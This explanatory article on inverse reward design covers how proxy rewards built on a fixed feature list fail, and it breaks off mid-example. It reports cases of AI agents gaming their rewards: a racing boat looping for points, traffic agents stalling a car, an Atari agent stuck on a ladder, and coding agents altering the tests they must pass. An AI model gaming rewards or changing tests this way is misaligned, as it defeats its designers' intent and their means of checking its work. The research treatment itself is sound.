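# Inverse reward design and rewards written over a fixed set of features

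## What is a proxy reward, and how can its features be the wrong ones?

Inverse reward design is a technique in artificial intelligence that lets an agent infer what its designer wants from the reward function the designer wrote. A reward function gives a number to each situation or course of action, and the agent acts to make the total as large as possible. Designers usually build the function from a short list of things the agent can measure. If the list leaves out something important, the agent can behave well wherever the designer tested it and badly elsewhere.

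*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces the technique with the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects the robot to encounter lawns and dirt tracks, so she trains a perception system to recognise grass and dirt, and writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. When deployed, the robot encounters lava, which the perception system has never seen. The system outputs a meaningless label, which produces an arbitrary reward, and the robot may well drive into the lava. Alice would have penalised lava heavily if she had thought of it.

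### The terms, with Alice's robot as the example

Researchers model a task like this as a Markov decision process, which has states (such as the cells of a grid), actions (such as moving north, south, east or west), the probability of reaching each next state after each action, and a reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also fix the number of time steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, for every state. For example, a policy might take the track nine times in ten at the fork. A path, which most papers call a trajectory, is the sequence of states that results from following a policy once, such as gate, track, track, target.

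A feature is a measurable property of a state or path that a reward can depend on, such as the number of grass cells crossed. The feature set is the fixed list of these features. Suppose the robot's feature set has four: dirt cells, grass cells, lava cells, and whether it reached the target. The totals of these features along a path are the feature counts, written φ. A route to the target over eight dirt cells has the counts (8, 0, 0, 1), and a shortcut over four grass cells has (0, 4, 0, 1).

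A linear reward multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Alice gives dirt a weight of −1 per cell, grass −3 and the target +10. She writes nothing about lava, so its weight is effectively 0. The dirt route then scores 10 − 8 = 2 and the lawn scores 10 − 12 = −2, so the robot takes the dirt, as she intended. If a policy is random, its feature counts are averages. A policy that takes the dirt route nine times in ten and the lawn otherwise has expected counts of 7.2 dirt cells and 0.4 grass cells, and an expected reward of 10 − 7.2 − 1.2 = 1.6. With a linear reward, a policy's feature counts are therefore enough to compute its score.

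The linear form is an assumption about what people want, and it remains common. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that query people about their preferences, uses this formula with features that an engineer may write by hand, a program may learn, or a language model may supply. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked research teams how they had arrived at the rewards for their simulated cars. All eight teams that answered had started from a linear reward and adjusted its weights or features by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

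The proxy reward is the reward function Alice wrote. The true reward is the function that would score outcomes as she would on full consideration, and the robot never sees it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent, for which the number of unit tests passed can serve as a proxy, while the true reward covers everything the company wants from its software. The training environment is the one Alice had in mind or tested in. A test environment is one the robot meets later, for which she never checked the proxy.

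In a test environment, the robot can take a route over two cells of dirt and two of lava. The proxy scores this route 10 − 2 − 0 = 8 and the dirt route 2, so the robot crosses the lava. If the true reward has the same weights except for −50 on each lava cell, the lava route's true score is −92. The robot's regret is the difference between the highest true reward it could have earned and the true reward it got, here 2 − (−92) = 94. Marklund and colleagues formalize Alice's ignorance by assuming that, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy carries no further information about the environment in which the agent acts.

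Some proxy rewards have the right features but the wrong weights. Knox and colleagues could calculate the relevant scores for nine published driving rewards, and seven of them gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to leaving the car parked. A larger collision penalty would reverse that ranking, but this kind of fix isn't available when the proxy lacks the relevant feature, because there is no weight to change.

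An agent's prior is the probability it gives each possible true reward before seeing any evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives each one afterwards. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether Alice minds about grass. If people who mind write a grass penalty nine times in ten, and people who don't mind write one once in ten, then seeing her penalty moves the robot's probability that she minds from a prior of 50% to a posterior of 90%.

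Inverse reinforcement learning applies this reasoning to behaviour by inferring a reward function from the actions of someone pursuing it. A robot that watches Alice walk round a lawn might conclude that she dislikes grass, but she might equally like dirt. Several distinct rewards can make the same policy optimal, which *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as the basic difficulty of the field. In inverse reward design, the robot instead infers what Alice wanted from a reward function she wrote and the environment she wrote it for.

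### Limited agents and fallible designers

The idea that a designer might hand over one reward while wanting another is older than Alice. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, posed it as a search problem. There is a learning agent, a set R of rewards it could be given, a range of environments with a probability for each, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole history h by the designer's real goal. The best reward to hand over is

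arg max over r in R of E[F(h)],

that is, the reward that leads this particular agent to the highest fitness on average. Nothing in the formula requires the winner to be F itself. In one of their experiments an agent on a small grid gains fitness only by eating, but it cannot eat while thirsty. Water earns no fitness at all. Yet of the 3,240 rewards they tried, every one that beat the best reward based on food alone also penalised thirst.

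*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, gives a starker example, in which the reward is linear in two features. A simulated bird lives among three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird cannot see a worm until it is standing on it. When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. It got stuck because its model of the world kept predicting food where it had found food before. A bird moving at random ate 60.5. The best reward in the search led the bird to eat 408.7, with a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things it had not done recently.

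The better proxy makes up for a weakness in the bird, so a more capable bird should need it less. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by keeping the worm visible and varying how many steps ahead the bird could plan. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach food from anywhere on the grid, the designer's own goal worked as well as any proxy.

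Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adapted the reward design problem by placing the weakness in the designer instead of the agent. Their version consists of a true reward, a world model (a Markov decision process without its reward), a set of proxy rewards the designer could write, and a model of how the agent will behave under each. The designer believes the agent will act in that world model, and she is good but not perfect at picking a proxy that leads to behaviour with a high true reward there. In the inverse problem, the agent knows all of these except the true reward, which it must infer from the proxy it received.

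The change matters because better planning closes the gap in the bird's case but doesn't help Alice, since a robot that plans better finds the way across the lava sooner. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this sort. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimises a proxy brings about catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe.

Real reward functions mix the two motives. In 13 of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, the reward contained terms that guide how the car drives, such as a penalty for changing lanes, alongside terms that measure whether the drive went well. They examined eight of the 13 closely, and none separated the two kinds of term. A person or machine reading such a reward has to guess which terms the designer cares about for their own sake.

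### Why the list of features is short

Alice could have written a longer list. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a designer in her position to someone drafting a contract. A complete contract would specify what each party owes in every possible state of the world, and economists and legal scholars have long held that writing one is routinely impossible. Even a seemingly complete order, such as 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

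A proxy reward can leave out something that matters, partly because people do not foresee every case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, with a reward that counts only boxes. When a vase is later in the way, the robot knocks it over.

Writing reward terms also takes effort, even for cases that someone could foresee. Knox and colleagues list what a reward for driving might have to cover: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. If the reward leaves out the passengers' experience, the car has no reason to avoid harsh acceleration. But every added term needs a weight, and the weights interact. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that must walk, keep its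 balance, make contact with a heavy object and push it smoothly. Too much weight on any one of these disrupts the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that for narrow tasks, such as following another car or keeping a lane, a few measurements such as speed, relative speed, headway and steering angle are often enough for a car to learn. A designer who stops adding terms when the tests look good will end up with a list suited to the situations tested.

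Other things matter but are hard to measure. A reward cannot include a quantity that nobody knows how to compute, just as a contract cannot depend on a fact that no court could verify. For example, it is fairly easy to reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they teach to the test and neglect what it doesn't measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that, for the same reason, a designer should sometimes leave out a feature that is easy to measure when important related features are hard to measure.

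A person hired to carry the boxes would walk around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, because law, custom, reputation and embarrassment fill in what the contract omits. The robot has only the written reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They argue by analogy with contracts, and note that the analogy is imperfect. A human contractor has his own interests, whereas a robot and its designer are supposed to share a goal. But the reasons for leaving things out don't depend on that difference, since they concern the person writing the contract or reward.

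Having a machine write the reward doesn't help much either. Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and revises reward code, produced a reward that led a simulated humanoid to deliver a package by throwing it, although the instruction was to push it. Lee and colleagues explain that Eureka revised its rewards using only numerical scores, not the robot's movements. Their own system, in which a model revises the reward based on videos of the robot, got the humanoid to push the package, but the rewards it writes are still weighted sums.

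### Four kinds of mismatch

A reward's features can be wrong in several ways, and what an agent could do about it varies a lot between them. It helps to distinguish the designer's feature set from the agent's, because the agent may perceive things the designer never put in the reward, and the designer may care about things the agent cannot perceive.

| Case | The mismatch | Example | What the agent's feature set contains |
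|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The agent has the feature, but it never occurred in training | The robot can detect lava; Alice's test grounds had none | The feature that matters, with its weight left open |
| (b) | Two features coincide in training and separate later | Two terrain sensors agree on grass, dirt and target, and disagree on lava | Both features, with the split of weight between them left open |
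| (c) | No named feature exists, but the raw observations differ | There is no lava detector, but lava gives unusual sensor readings | Raw readings that carry the difference |
| (d) | The agent's features cannot tell the good case from the bad one | Lava and dirt look identical to the robot | Nothing that separates the two |

In case (a), no path in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava count is always zero, and a weight of −50, 0 or +50 on it would have produced the same driving. In case (b), two sensors always give the same count, so only the sum of their weights affects behaviour. Alice could have put 10 on one and 0 on the other, or 5 on each, without noticing any change. Similarly, in the boat-racing game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite, the designers thought of points and winning as going together, but the boat found a loop where it could collect points without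 finishing the race. A feature is underspecified if the agent has it but the evidence doesn't determine its weight.

Case (c) is closer to what a real robot faces, because a designer who forgot about lava would not build a lava detector. Alice might collect sensor readings from grass, dirt and the target and fit a linear reward directly to those readings. Lava then gets whatever score the fitted weights give it. Its readings still differ from those of the other three, so an agent that works with the raw readings could use that difference to recognize lava as unfamiliar.

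In case (d), the agent has a missing feature, which is something that matters to the true reward but is absent from the agent's own set. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) represents this with a matrix A. The designer sees the features φ(s) of a state s, but the agent sees only Aφ(s), which may be a subset or a blend of them. In one example, five cells in a row have true rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right, and the agent perceives only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy is to go right and shuttle between the last two cells, while going left and shuttling between the first two is terrible. If the agent is equally likely to start in any cell, both policies have the same feature counts in the agent's features, so no reward written in those features would rank one above the other.

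The border between (c) and (d) is not sharp, because a difference in the readings helps only if the reward can express it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that sees terrain as red, green and blue values. If the colour of lava lay halfway between those of dirt and the target, a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of the three values, would always score lava halfway between dirt and the target. No choice of weights could make lava the worst of the three, even though the robot can see it. Alice's original robot is also a borderline case, for a different reason. Its reward depends on the labels from the perception system, so lava labelled "dirt" is case (d) for a robot that receives only the labels, and case (c) for one that can also use the raw readings behind them.

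## How much harm does it do to leave a feature out of the reward?

Crossing the lava lowered Alice's true reward by 94 points, but that figure depends on the example's value of −50 for each lava cell. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked more generally when leaving out a feature does harm, and how much. They proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that pursues any incomplete reward far enough can drive the true reward down without limit. Later authors have questioned how often those conditions hold, and have also found rewards that do as much damage even though they leave out no features.

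### A world with limited resources

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L. An attribute is a feature that the person always wants more of, so keeping off lava would count as one, but the number of lava cells crossed would not. The true reward U(s), which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call utility, rises with every attribute but need not be a weighted sum of them.

Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The function C also rises with every attribute, so once all the resources are in use, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ.

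The designer writes a proxy reward that depends on J of the L attributes, where J < L, and that rises with each of those J. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, staying within the feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go. It may take any path that meets these conditions.

Theorem 1 describes what happens to the attributes that the designer omitted. If the world settles into a final state s*, then

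s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k.

The robot lowers every attribute outside the proxy to its minimum. Suppose it stopped while an omitted attribute was still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute a little would free some resources, which the robot could use to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the robot could not have maximized it yet.

Leaving a feature out of the reward is not always disastrous. The missing feature may be a type of floor that is harmless, or something the person cares little about. Someone with a slight preference about the colour of a delivery van loses little if the robot ignores it.

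### When the loss has no limit

A small example shows how the harm can grow. Let there be two attributes, a and b, with

U = 2 − e^(−a) − e^(−b) and a + b ≤ 0,

and let the proxy be a alone. Each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, and a shortage gets worse quickly. The robot starts at (−1, 1) and keeps all the resources in use, so each unit of a that it adds costs a unit of b.

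The table also gives each attribute's sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is the true reward gained per unit of resource spent on it. Here a unit of either attribute uses one unit of resource, so the sensitivities are e^(−a) and e^(−b).

| State (a, b) | Proxy | True reward | Sensitivity of a | Sensitivity of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1.09 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
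| (1, −1) | 1 | −1.09 | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| (2, −2) | 2 | −5.52 | 0.14 | 7.39 |
| (3, −3) | 3 | −18.1 | 0.05 | 20.1 |

At first the robot helps, because a was scarce and b was plentiful. Past (0, 0) each exchange loses more than it gains, but the proxy keeps rising at the same rate. The robot stops only when b reaches its floor.

Theorem 2 generalises this. Call a problem u-costly if pushing the proxy to its limit brings the true reward down to u or lower. (If the proxy only returns to its highest values from time to time, the true reward need only fall that low from time to time.) Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that these two statements are equivalent:

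- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that the problem is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

The damage the robot does therefore grows without limit as the floor gets lower. In the example, the true reward reaches −100 when the floor on b is about −4.6.

A set is compact if it includes its own boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. The condition therefore means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. The example satisfies this condition because a true reward of at least −18.1 requires both a and b to be at least about −3. Since a and b cannot add up to more than 0, neither can exceed about 3, so all such states fit inside a box.

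The proof that compactness leads to harm extends the argument for Theorem 1. If the set of feasible states with a true reward of at least u is compact, the proxy, being continuous, reaches a maximum on it. From the state where it does, lowering an omitted attribute frees resources that can be spent on raising the proxy, provided the floor is low enough. The new state has a higher proxy than any state in the set, so it lies outside the set and its true reward is below u. A robot that pushes the proxy to its limit must raise it at least that high, so it also ends up with a true reward below u. Conversely, if compactness fails, there is some incomplete proxy, and some route for the robot, along which the true reward keeps returning to an acceptable level.

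*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a simple case in which leaving out a feature does no harm. The true reward is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Each unit the robot moves from x to y loses one point of true reward and gains two, no matter how many it has already moved, so the proxy and the true reward rise together.

Compactness always fails like this when the true reward and the cost are both weighted sums, because the exchange rate between attributes never changes. The harm then depends on which attribute the designer omits. If the proxy in Neth's case were x, every exchange would lose a point, and the loss would grow as long as y could keep falling.

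Theorem 2 therefore applies only if the true reward or the cost is nonlinear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition (Proposition 1). Each attribute's sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows, and must approach zero. The true reward and the cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and the cost of an extra unit must stay above some positive number. The example with a and b meets all these requirements.

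### A recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. It has four attributes, which are ad revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). The true reward is their sum, and users' limited attention imposes the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only A and B in the proxy reward. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. In their simulation, the true reward rose, levelled off and then fell. Every other pair of attributes also led to a loss in the end.

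Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a total of 16. If it shifts attention evenly from C and D to A and B, it passes through (5, 5, 5, 5), which has the highest possible total, 20. It finishes near (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), for a total of 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this as a case of Theorem 2, but it fits only loosely. The model requires a cost function that increases with each attribute, and the square of an attribute does so only when the attribute is zero or more. No attribute can therefore have a floor below zero, so the loss stays bounded.

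How serious a fall from 16 to 14.1 is depends on the reference point. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two. Baseline value is what the person would get if nobody deployed the agent, and anything below it is harmful. Orthogonal value is what the person would get from a simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, and is typically much lower. Performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. On this scale, a robot that knocks over a vase is harmful but not catastrophic. If the recommender's baseline is 16 and a ranking unrelated to anyone's preferences would score 0, a score of 14.1 is about 12% of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value.

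### Floors, time and trade-offs

Theorem 2 requires a very low floor, and real floors may be higher. Neth illustrates this with a second pair of attributes, x and y, which cannot go below 0 and must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The true reward is x + y and the proxy is x. Compactness holds, and the robot always ends at about (4.25, 0). If it starts at (3, 3), the true reward falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), the true reward rises from 4 to 4.25, so the person is better off with the incomplete proxy than with no robot.

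Neth also finds compactness too strict, because it rules out any true reward that has a lowest possible value. An incomplete proxy can do harm even when the true reward is of this kind.

Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse for the person than the starting state. By Theorem 1, a robot that reaches a final state drives that attribute to its floor, so it leaves the person worse off than at the start. In Neth's example, the condition holds when the starting state is (3, 3) but not when it is (2, 2).

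Given Theorem 1, Actual Balance nearly assumes the conclusion. But it is easier to judge than compactness, because it concerns the present world rather than infinitely distant states. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of papers published can ask whether any number of papers would make up for all of them being insignificant.

Neth measures the loss in two ways. Ideal proxy loss, which is the robot's regret, is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the state the robot reaches. Here it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Actual proxy loss is the value of the starting state minus the value of the final state. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). If the loss from finding out the true reward is smaller than the ideal proxy loss, finding it out is better than maximising the proxy.

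Both theorems describe the end of the process but not how long it takes. In the example with a and b, a robot that ran out of time at (0, 0) would have done only good.

The model also assumes that every attribute competes with every other for resources. That was true of Alice's test environment, where the quicker route crossed the lava. If the lava lay far from any useful route, avoiding it would take no extra time, so the robot would stay off it even without a penalty for crossing it. Leaving a feature out does harm only where the robot can increase the proxy reward by sacrificing that feature.

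### Two ways to avoid the loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can still gain if the robot leaves the omitted attributes alone, or if the designer keeps changing the proxy. They still assume compactness, and also that each extra unit of an attribute brings a smaller gain and takes more resources than the last.

In Proposition 2, the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting value. The designer sets the proxy equal to the true reward with those attributes fixed, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true reward. This is hard because the robot has to preserve things that nobody listed for it. It may also leave the robot able to do very little. At (−1, 1) in the example, all the resources are in use, so a robot that must keep b at 1 cannot raise a.

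Changing the proxy works only if the robot does not waste resources. A wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and Proposition 3 shows that the designer's only safe choice would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy.

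By Theorem 3, the proxy should include the J attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state. Within some distance of that state, any change by an efficient robot that raises the proxy also raises the true reward, because it moves resources from attributes that matter less to attributes that matter more. At (−1, 1), a has a sensitivity of 2.72 and b has a sensitivity of 0.37, so moving a tenth of a unit from b to a raises the true reward from −1.09 to −0.87.

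Proposition 4 repeats this step, with the designer choosing new attributes at regular intervals. It guarantees improvement as long as the robot cannot leave the safe neighbourhood between updates and the J + 1 highest sensitivities are not all equal. The guarantee fails if the robot moves too fast. For example, if it moved 2.5 units from b to a before the designer chose new attributes, it would go from (−1, 1) to (1.5, −1.5), where the true reward is −2.7.

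Proposition 5 combines the two remedies. At each update, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. The process converges to the best feasible state. In the recommender example, starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the designer could first put A and C in the proxy, which would move the system to (5, 1, 5, 7), for a total of 18. Using B and D next would move it to (5, 5, 5, 5).

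The proxy never contained more than two attributes at once, but the designer had to be able to measure all four and know how much each mattered at every stage. Neth objects that someone who could measure all this would have little reason to use a proxy. He more modestly suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse, and then trying to write a better proxy. This requires only a general sense of whether life is improving, but it guarantees no gain, since the first step might do harm. Designers already revise rewards by trial and error, though usually without knowing the sensitivities that these proofs rely on.

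### Experiments with more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early set of experiments on what happens to the true reward as optimisation gets stronger. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the proxies into three kinds:

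- **Misweighting:** the proxy and the true reward contain the same considerations, with different weights.
- **Ontological:** the proxy uses a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- **Scope:** the proxy covers too small an area or period, such as speeds on the highway but not on local streets.

For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes and scored the resulting behaviour by the true reward. The largest network had hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as the smallest.

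| Kind of flaw | Proxies tested | Proxies for which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 |

The COVID simulation comes closest to simply leaving a feature out of the reward. The true reward covered health, the economy and political cost, and one proxy ignored political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. But these early restrictions came before the public could see many signs of illness, when they would be least popular.

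In the insulin simulation, the proxy measured only the patient's health risk, while the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin, but their treatment cost more than that of smaller networks, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit.

In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. For example, one traffic proxy rewarded average speed. Smaller networks merged their car onto the highway, slowing the others slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, so highway traffic never had to slow down, but the stopped car's passengers made no progress. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have helped much either, since it was still positive in most of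 the environments.

Pan and colleagues designed these proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail in general. The count also depends on the measure of capability. They list the misweighted Atari proxy as harmless because larger networks did no worse, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell. Similar failures have since appeared in language models, including coding agents that alter the tests they are meant to pass.

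### Can a complete list still do harm?

A proxy reward can cause harm even if it includes every attribute the person cares about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attributes and limits of the 2021 model, but assumes a proxy that rises with each of these attributes and gets only the trade-offs between them wrong. The paper proves that, if the attributes are bounded, some proxy of this kind drives the true reward to a level η or lower exactly when the true reward is that low somewhere on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls (Theorem 6.1).

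The example with a and b shows that a small error in the proxy can do as much harm as leaving out a feature. If neither attribute can fall below −3, the frontier runs from (−3, 3) to (3, −3). The proxy 1.1a + b weights the attributes almost equally, but it is highest at (3, −3), where the true reward is −18.1. Omitting b leads to the same point. Equal weights would not solve the problem, because a + b is 0 everywhere on the frontier. No weighted sum of a and b singles out (0, 0), the state the person wants most.

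Cross and colleagues also consider a strict test, which a proxy passes only if it is within a small tolerance of the true reward in nearly all sampled states. They show that, in a continuous world, for any such test, some proxy passes and still leads a powerful optimiser to the worst possible state (Theorem 5.1). This proxy has a very narrow spike at that state, which sampling almost always misses.

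These results show that more kinds of proxy can be dangerous, but they prove less about each kind. Under the conditions of Theorem 2, every incomplete proxy does harm, whereas Cross and colleagues prove only that some harmful proxy exists. They acknowledge that training might rarely produce one.

A designer can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study a world with three states. The agent earns 0 in a common state, −1 in an intermediate state and a large reward M at the goal. It must pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal. It then returns to the common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε.

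Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. Going round this loop earns a true reward of 0.97 per step on average. Suppose also that the proxy is correct except that it gives 5 for the intermediate state. An agent that stays in that state earns 5 per step under the proxy, compared with 1.03 for going round the loop, but its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state world. Their proxies mix each state's true reward with its value, meaning how much reward it leads to later. However small the share of value, the agent gets stuck in the intermediate state if M is large enough and ε small enough (Theorem 1). They also show that such a proxy can arise when a program learns a reward from people's choices. If people look ahead but the program assumes they judge only immediate reward, it can learn the value instead of the reward (Theorem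 2).

The proof covers only this small world, where the loss is bounded. But the mistake is natural, since many of the driving rewards Knox and colleagues reviewed included terms meant to guide the car. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top.

### How much would a designer have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues estimate how much information a safe proxy would need. For a highly capable agent, their Theorem 1 gives

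I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D.

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy r̂ carries about the true reward r*. On the right, p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D measures the gap between safe performance and the performance of an agent with an arbitrary goal. Any particular safe outcome may be unattainable, so the designer in effect has to list about 1/p alternatives.

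This bound depends heavily on its inputs. If safe performance is 0.5, the term for an arbitrary goal is 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or just under 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers, because describing a single outcome, such as the whole future of a company's software, might take terabytes. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on that expectation as well as on the theorem.

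The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This assumption fails when the reward is linear in a few known features, because a handful of weights then determines the reward of every outcome. The paper's Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes that share a reward, but the groups' rewards must still be independent. The bound is therefore most relevant to whatever the designer's features don't capture.

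Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy, combined with some limit on how strongly the agent optimises it, lets the agent do better than one that knows nothing about its environment or the true reward. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Similarly, in the worked example, a robot that stops near (0, 0) does good with a proxy that leaves out half of what matters.

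These theorems concern an agent that maximises a proxy fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether an agent that keeps learning what its designer wants could avoid catastrophe without such limits on its abilities.

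## How does inverse reward design infer what the designer wanted?

Alice chose her proxy reward over others she could have written because of how it would make the robot drive in the training environment. In inverse reward design, the robot works backwards from that choice to the true rewards that would have made it sensible.

### The formal problem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an inverse reward design problem by five things:

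- R, the hypothesis space, which contains every reward function the robot regards as possible.
- M̃, the world model of the training environment.
- R̃, the set of proxy rewards the designer could have written.
- π(ξ | r̃, M̃), the agent model, which is the probability that the robot follows path ξ in the training environment when its reward is r̃.
- r̃, the proxy the designer did write.

Inverse reward design aims to recover the true reward r*, or at least a posterior over R. Since the rewards are linear, a list of weights represents each one: w̃ for the proxy, w* for the true reward, and w for any candidate the robot is considering.

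R and R̃ need not be the same set. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) lets the designer write only linear rewards while the robot also considers nonlinear ones. This is possible because the inference uses only the behaviour a proxy produces, which any candidate reward can score.

Assumption 1, which links the proxy to the true reward, is that a designer is more likely to write a proxy that leads to better behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. The assumption doesn't cover behaviour anywhere else, and it doesn't require the proxy to resemble the true reward. If the robot drives equally well in training whether the proxy gives lava a weight of 0 or −50, Alice is equally likely to write either weight.

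### The designer model

To apply Bayes' rule, the robot needs P(w̃ | w*, M̃), the probability that a designer with true weights w* writes the proxy w̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build it in four steps.

1. Predict how the robot will behave under the proxy. They assume that the designer expects it to take path ξ with a probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)). A path that scores one point more is then e, or about 2.7, times as likely. (Their paper prints w in this formula, but the proxy's weights w̃ are clearly meant.)
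2. Average the feature counts over those paths. Call the result φ̃.
3. Score these average counts by the true reward, which gives w*·φ̃.
4. Turn the score into a probability:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows, her probability of picking the best one available approaches 1. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight in w*, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Mindermann and colleagues use β = 0.5 with weights that range from −9 to 9. They warn that setting β too low makes learning inefficient and that a high value can lead to overfitting.

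Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form from a weak assumption. Suppose all we know about a person is that her choices fall short of the best option by some amount ε on average. Many probability distributions fit that description, and the exponential one has the highest entropy, so it adds the least further information. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. The formula is therefore a reasonable default, but the derivation is not evidence that real engineers make mistakes in this pattern.

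### A worked example

Suppose the training environment offers two paths to the target. Path A crosses 4 dirt cells, and path B crosses 1 dirt cell and 2 grass cells. Both reach the target, so the target's weight adds the same amount to each path's reward and can be left out. The counts of dirt, grass and lava are (4, 0, 0) for A and (1, 2, 0) for B.

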